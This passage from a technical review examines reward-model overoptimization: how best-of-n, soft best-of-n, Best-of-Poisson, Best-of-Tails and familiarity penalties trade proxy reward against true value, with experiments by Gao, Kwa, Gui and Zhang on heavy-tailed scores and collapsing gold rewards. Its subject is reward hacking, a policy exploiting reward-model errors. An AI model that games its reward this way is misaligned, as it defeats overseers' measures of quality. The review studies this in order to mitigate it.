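The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. Most other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also gives Inference-Time Pessimism an advantage, because its β was the best of those tried, while n stayed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong tasks offer little room for improvement. On such tasks, the ideal policy raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen.

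### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/β). A very large β makes this an ordinary draw from the base model, and a very small β makes it best-of-n. As with best-of-n, no answer can become more than n times as likely as it is under the base model.

Soft best-of-n gives little protection against a huge error if its weights use raw scores. If one of 64 answers scores 30 and the others score at most 3, soft best-of-n with β = 1 returns the answer that scored 30 almost every time. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by converting scores to ranks between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the top-ranked answer then has only 2.7 times the weight of one at the 90th percentile, however large its error.

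They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n equal to 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ. Averaging the density ratio n × u^(n−1) over this n gives

(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)).

The largest ratio is μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws. With an average of 16 draws, the KL divergence is 1.78 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

Best-of-Poisson is attractive because it nearly matches a KL-optimal policy without any training. Khalaf and colleagues found that at equal mean reward, its KL divergence exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007 nats. But this result assumes uniformly distributed rewards, so Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the policy trained on ranks, not the one that KL-penalized RL would produce from raw heavy-tailed scores. This difference is an advantage when reward error is heavy-tailed.

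For large μ, Best-of-Poisson weights the top of the ranking almost exactly as best-of-n does. It therefore loses true value in the same way when μ is too large, so its benefit depends on choosing μ well. HedgeTune, the tuning method described earlier for n, also chooses μ or, for a fixed n, β. Reducing β in soft best-of-n helps as long as higher-ranked answers within a set of draws tend to be better, after weighting each answer by its chance of being returned. The best β is where the weighted covariance between rank and true value within a set, averaged over sets, reaches zero. The paper's theorem uses the covariance over all returned answers pooled, which agrees with this condition only for large n.

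Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores that HedgeTune needs from a stronger but more expensive judge, in a one-time calibration. They tested the method in two settings:

- **A controlled error.** They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy reward accurate except among the top-scored answers, where true value fell as the score rose. With the error confined to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% more mean true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 upward.
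- **Learned reward models.** They trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which stood in for true value, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true value rose and then fell with n, soft best-of-n with the right β held it at the peak. When the reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was the unselected base model.

These experiments show that it helps to know where the peak is, but not that the softer rules have a higher peak than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

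### Adjusting caution to the tail of the scores

A single setting of β may be too cautious for some questions and too bold for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the rule for each question without using true scores. After dividing the scores by the largest possible score, they give each draw the weight

(1 + (α − 1) × U/β)^(1/(α−1)).

These are the same power weights as in the Rényi solution, with t fixed instead of adjusted to meet a limit. As α approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 the weight grows linearly with the score.

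To choose α, they measure how closely the best scores crowd together near the maximum of 1. Let κ be the average, over the top K draws, of

ln( gap of the (K+1)-th best score / gap of this draw's score ),

where the gap is the distance below 1 and K is about √N. This is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate a tail index. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, such as the median over questions. A large κ gives the cautious straight-line weights.

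Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to describe a large κ, meaning that many bounded scores lie near the maximum, not that rare scores are enormous. They reason from an upper bound on the shortfall in true value. In this bound, exponential weights do more harm than good when many answers score near the maximum. When high scores are rare, exponential weights are better at picking them out.

Hsu and colleagues tested three base models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with up to 1,024 draws. They report that their method was more accurate than Inference-Time Pessimism and avoided the drop in accuracy that best-of-n eventually showed with more draws. A test with a learned judge of answer quality gave a similar result. However, their formula for Inference-Time Pessimism makes the weight proportional to U and leaves out the threshold t. With that formula, if scores average 0.5, no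 answer can become more than twice as likely, whatever β is. This may partly explain why Inference-Time Pessimism stopped improving early in their comparison.

The main objection is that the tail of the scores doesn't determine the tail of the errors. Suppose true value is normal and the error is Student-t in one case, and the reverse in another. The proxy reward has the same distribution in both cases, so any rule based only on scores behaves identically. Yet strict selection loses its whole gain in the first case and finds better and better answers in the second.

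The objection is weaker when true value is bounded, as in right-or-wrong tasks. Scores and errors then differ by at most a fixed amount, so a heavy upper tail in the scores must come from error. But the scores don't show whether right or wrong answers get the largest overestimates. The theory in *Best-of-Tails* doesn't address this, because it uses a single root-mean-square figure for the reward model's error, whatever the value of κ.

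The method also isn't designed for rare, enormous errors. In the Student-t example with errors up to 10,000, a typical set of 1,024 draws has a top score of about 10, or 0.001 after rescaling. The estimate of κ is then close to zero, so α is close to 1, the bold setting. But with β = 0.1 the weights differ by only about 1%, so the method picks an answer almost at random. Even in settings that suit the method, Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws and misleading when the scores form several clusters. The developer also has to choose β, K and κ₀.

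### Adding information about unfamiliar answers

Rényi-optimal policies, soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and the ideal form of Inference-Time Pessimism all favour higher scores, so for a single question none of them can beat the best top-quantile cutoff. Using information about an answer beyond its score can help a method beat that cutoff.

*From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes answers that look unfamiliar. The method trains a second, smaller network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for an answer. This network learns from the base model's own answers to a set of prompts, so it needs no correctness labels. Its predictions are accurate on typical answers but tend to be poor on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. "Curiosity" in the title refers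 to a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states where predictions are poor.

The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and the OASST reward model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512. BBH-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

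| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model with familiarity gave the highest accuracy, which fell little as n grew. On the other two benchmarks, returning the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked better than the combination. Familiarity can therefore be a useful signal, but part of the improvement comes from relying less on a weak reward model.

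The choice of features mattered too. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, with 80% of the weight on the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0%, compared with 74.9% when the predictor instead learned the outputs of a random network. The developer needs access to the reward model's internal features and must choose the penalty weight, which is difficult without some labelled answers.

The supporting theorem covers a simplified case in which true reward is a linear function of an answer's features. Under further conditions on the reward model and the predictor, the method's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). The method's shortfall from the truly best of the n answers also becomes negligible relative to that answer's value as n grows.

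When reward error is heavy-tailed, the penalty's effectiveness depends mainly on whether it grows with the overestimate. If an answer is overrated by 1,000 and its prediction error is large enough to cancel that, the adjusted score has a lighter tail and selection can be stricter. An overrated answer with ordinary-looking features still wins. The penalty may also cause a correct answer that takes an unusual approach to lose to a familiar wrong one.

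## What have experiments on language models shown?

Several experiments have found that strong selection on a reward model's scores can make a language model's answers worse. There is much less evidence that heavy-tailed errors are the cause. Light-tailed errors can also make the top-scored answers worse than those ranked below them, if the errors depend on the answers' true value. To show a heavy tail, researchers have to measure how quickly scores or errors become rarer as they get more extreme, not just whether answers get worse.

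### A "gold" reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxy rewards. In most runs, the base model was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters.

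With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The term with b makes the curve turn down. If true value and error were independent and normal, the gain of the KL-optimal policy would be exactly proportional to d.

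The gain disappears slowly after the peak. According to the formulas, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. If best-of-n peaked at n = 100, for example, it would take about 5 million draws to lose the whole gain. With still more draws, the formula puts the gold score below the base model's. Errors independent of true value can't cause that, so if the formula held that far, the errors would have to depend on true value.

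Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the base model, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller b for both methods, so the gold score fell less. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

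These results don't show that the errors were heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues proved that the gold score would keep rising with the proxy reward if true value were normally distributed and the error were independent of it and either normal or confined to a narrow range. The fall in gold score therefore rules out that case, but the errors could still be light-tailed if they depend on true value. They attribute the fall to strong selection finding answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

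### Why reinforcement learning used more KL divergence

Both the rise and the fall in the gold score took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n always samples from the base model, so its KL divergence grows only as ln n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

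This comparison shows how one training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), behaved in practice. It doesn't test the earlier ranking of best-of-n against the KL-optimal policy, which gains the most proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence. A trained model may be far from that policy, because training can also change the model in ways that don't affect the reward. Almost all of these runs also had no KL penalty.

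The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning initially needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it works well within one method.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports one set of experiments with KL penalties of different strengths. A penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

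The fitted curve also suggests that retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning would help. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and collect new preference data before each one, the total gain rises by b × d × ln k, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. With four stages, the predicted gain at the distance of the original peak is 2.4 times as large. The experiments did not test this extrapolation.

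Methods that train without a separate reward model produce a curve of the same shape as reinforcement learning does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true value. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Win rates eventually declined even with a correction for answer length. Extreme scores from a separate reward model can't explain that decline, because these methods don't use one.

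The main weakness of the gold-model design is that the gold and proxy models may make the same mistakes. Both were GPT-3 models, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels. An answer that both models score too highly would count as a real improvement. The main experiments also used only one set of instructions, though the results looked similar in the WebGPT setting.

### Are the scores heavy-tailed?

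Kwa and colleagues directly examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, Starling-7B and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used a Llama 2 chat model to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which they scored with Starling. They judged the tails by comparing the scores with normal and exponential distributions and by estimating the tail index with the Hill estimator.

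| Reward model | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Random tokens | Roughly normal |
| Starling-7B | Random tokens | Ambiguous, with an outlier and an upper tail heavier than normal |
| Starling-7B | Generated by Llama 2 | Roughly normal, with a longer lower tail |

The results on generated text matter most, because a real base model doesn't produce random tokens. Hill estimates should settle at a stable value for a Pareto-type tail, but on this text they never did.

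These measurements are evidence of light tails only within the range the sample covers. If one answer in 100,000 had an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of missing all such answers. The measurements are also of the proxy reward U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that U would look light-tailed if X were heavy-tailed.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the experiments also included a search that repeatedly replaced tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, but a policy that returns it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model.

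The paper reports an increase in mean reward of 0.0257, but its own formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. A minus sign may be missing, since a base model mean of −0.3329 would give the printed result. The gain is tiny either way. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, top-quantile selection could keep only the best one in 630,000 answers, which would raise the mean by about 4.9 standard deviations if scores were normally distributed.

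The search therefore found no sequence of the kind that the theorem on catastrophic Goodhart requires, which a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. But it covered only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule one out.

If errors are light-tailed, something else has to explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on true value, because answers with very large errors may have features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails even though the open ones didn't.

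### Wrong programs at the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues looked for bad answers with top reward-model scores in PPE, a public collection of answers that a program can check. It contains 32 answers to each question, and the answers come from four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks, with about 500 questions each, are competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, following precise instructions and writing short Python programs. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

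For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scored answers with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate in six combinations, all in programming. Differences in the table are in percentage points, and the last column is the accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
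|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

The four reward models whose best n is 1 ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. They tended to score wrong programs above correct ones, which explains why selection lowered accuracy from the second draw onward without requiring any special property of the tail. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0 points).

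Starling-7B is the same reward model that appeared light-tailed on Llama 2's text. That apparently light tail didn't prevent a loss of 16.5 points on programs, though the model's scores on programs could have a different tail.

The programming data don't show which kind of tail was responsible. Gui and colleagues had only 32 answers per question, so they didn't try to estimate the tail's shape. They tested whether the spread of the highest scores could predict where limiting n would help, but it did worse than chance (an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). As in the theory for right-or-wrong tasks, the spread of the scores doesn't show whether the highest ones belong to right or wrong answers.

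The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. They more often had a description of the function and an explanation outside the code, but less often included examples or tests. These correlations don't show which features raised the scores.

The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B as the reward model, the four top-scored programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The top-scored programs from the other five reward models in the table were also better than average for some language models and worse for others. An n that is safe for one language model may be too high for another, even with the same reward model and task.

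All four language models in the collection date from 2024, so the rate of six failures in 65 may not apply to newer systems. The number of failures depends slightly on how many answers are treated as the top. With the top two instead of the top four, all six failures remained and another appeared in the science questions. With the top eight, Eurus-7B's result became slightly positive.

### A failure from a changed input format

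Gui and colleagues also tested larger values of n. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question included, as is normal, and once without it.

None of the eight combinations in the normal format showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy. In the answer-only format, accuracy clearly fell in one combination, MATH-500 with the Tulu-3 reward model. To find out why, the researchers ran two more tests that kept the usual chat format. In one, they replaced every question with the same placeholder, and in the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question.

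| Input to Tulu-3 | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% minus average | Best n tested | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6.0-point loss is statistically clear. The missing question can't fully explain it, because the loss nearly disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question. In the answer-only test, the researchers also put the answer where the user's message normally goes. This probably contributed to the failure, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

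Rare, enormous errors are unlikely to explain this failure. The best n was about 3 or 4, so accuracy began to fall as scores rose past roughly the 75th percentile. A defect confined to one answer in a thousand would have had almost no effect at such a small n. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure either, because the top-scored answers were shorter than the rest and less often marked a final answer clearly.

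The normal-format results are reassuring only up to n = 256. They also come from one language model and two mathematics benchmarks, where reward models tend to do well.

### Limiting n with labelled answers

Since the failures were confined to a few cases, Gui and colleagues tested whether a developer could find them in advance. For each combination in the PPE data, they split the questions in half. If the four top-scored answers in one half were worse than average, they chose the n up to 32 that gave the highest accuracy on that half and used it on the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

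Across all 65 combinations, this cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using best-of-32. Soft best-of-n on ranks, tuned on the same halves, raised it by 0.68 points. The difference of 0.17 points is not statistically clear. On the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.24 points and soft best-of-n by 9.16.

Those six combinations account for essentially all of the cap's average gain, since 6 × 9.24/65 = 0.85. The same calculation for the soft rule also gives 0.85, but its average gain was only 0.68, so it must have lost about 0.2 points on average in the other 59 combinations. The cap's advantage is that it leaves best-of-32 unchanged where there is no sign of a problem.

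The accuracy of the top four answers predicted very well where a cap would help, with an AUC of 0.983. The share of pairs ranked correctly did almost as well, at 0.972, and the data can't show which is the better predictor. Only 9 of the 130 halves clearly benefited from a cap, and 8 of those were in programming. In theory, a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail on the answers it scores highest, but in these data the reward models that failed on those answers were also poor overall.

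Either check requires answers whose correctness is known, and neither can detect a problem that appears only beyond n = 32.

### Training on artificially heavy-tailed scores

Zhang and colleagues introduced heavy tails to test their effect on KL-penalized RL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on conversations, then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, drawing four answers to each question. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the proxy reward. Every 10 steps, a stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored answers to 128 questions that weren't used in training. These scores stood in for true value.

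They described the original scores as approximately light-tailed. To make the tails heavier, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The answers stay in the same order, so the change wouldn't affect best-of-n or top-quantile selection.

With the KL penalty and the higher powers, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the evaluator's score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and then levelled off. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate the scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

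The experiment supports the idea that heavy-tailed rewards can make a KL penalty less reliable, but other explanations are possible:

- **The Rényi penalties were stronger.** The coefficient β was 1 in every run. Since Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, any given model received at least as large a penalty as it would have under KL. The runs with Rényi penalties may have done better partly because they moved less. A larger KL coefficient might also have prevented the collapse, but the experiment didn't test one.
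- **The powers also removed information.** At power 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, so differences between ordinary answers almost disappear. That could harm training even without any extreme scores.
- **GRPO already limits extreme scores.** With its standard rescaling, no reward in a group of four can exceed about 1.7. The training therefore didn't maximize the raw heavy-tailed reward that the theorems describe.

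The evaluator is also another reward model, so a higher score from it need not mean a better answer.

To check the power method, Zhang and colleagues instead added heavy-tailed random noise to the original scores. The evaluator's score again rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. They report no runs with a KL penalty for this test, so it doesn't show that the Rényi penalties caused this result. The noise also averaged zero for every answer. If it was drawn afresh each time, no answer was overrated on average, so the model had no lasting error to exploit.

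A second experiment examined reward-model exploitation. The scores had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under Rényi penalties. A separate reward model's score rose at first and then fell under the KL penalty, but not under the Rényi penalties.
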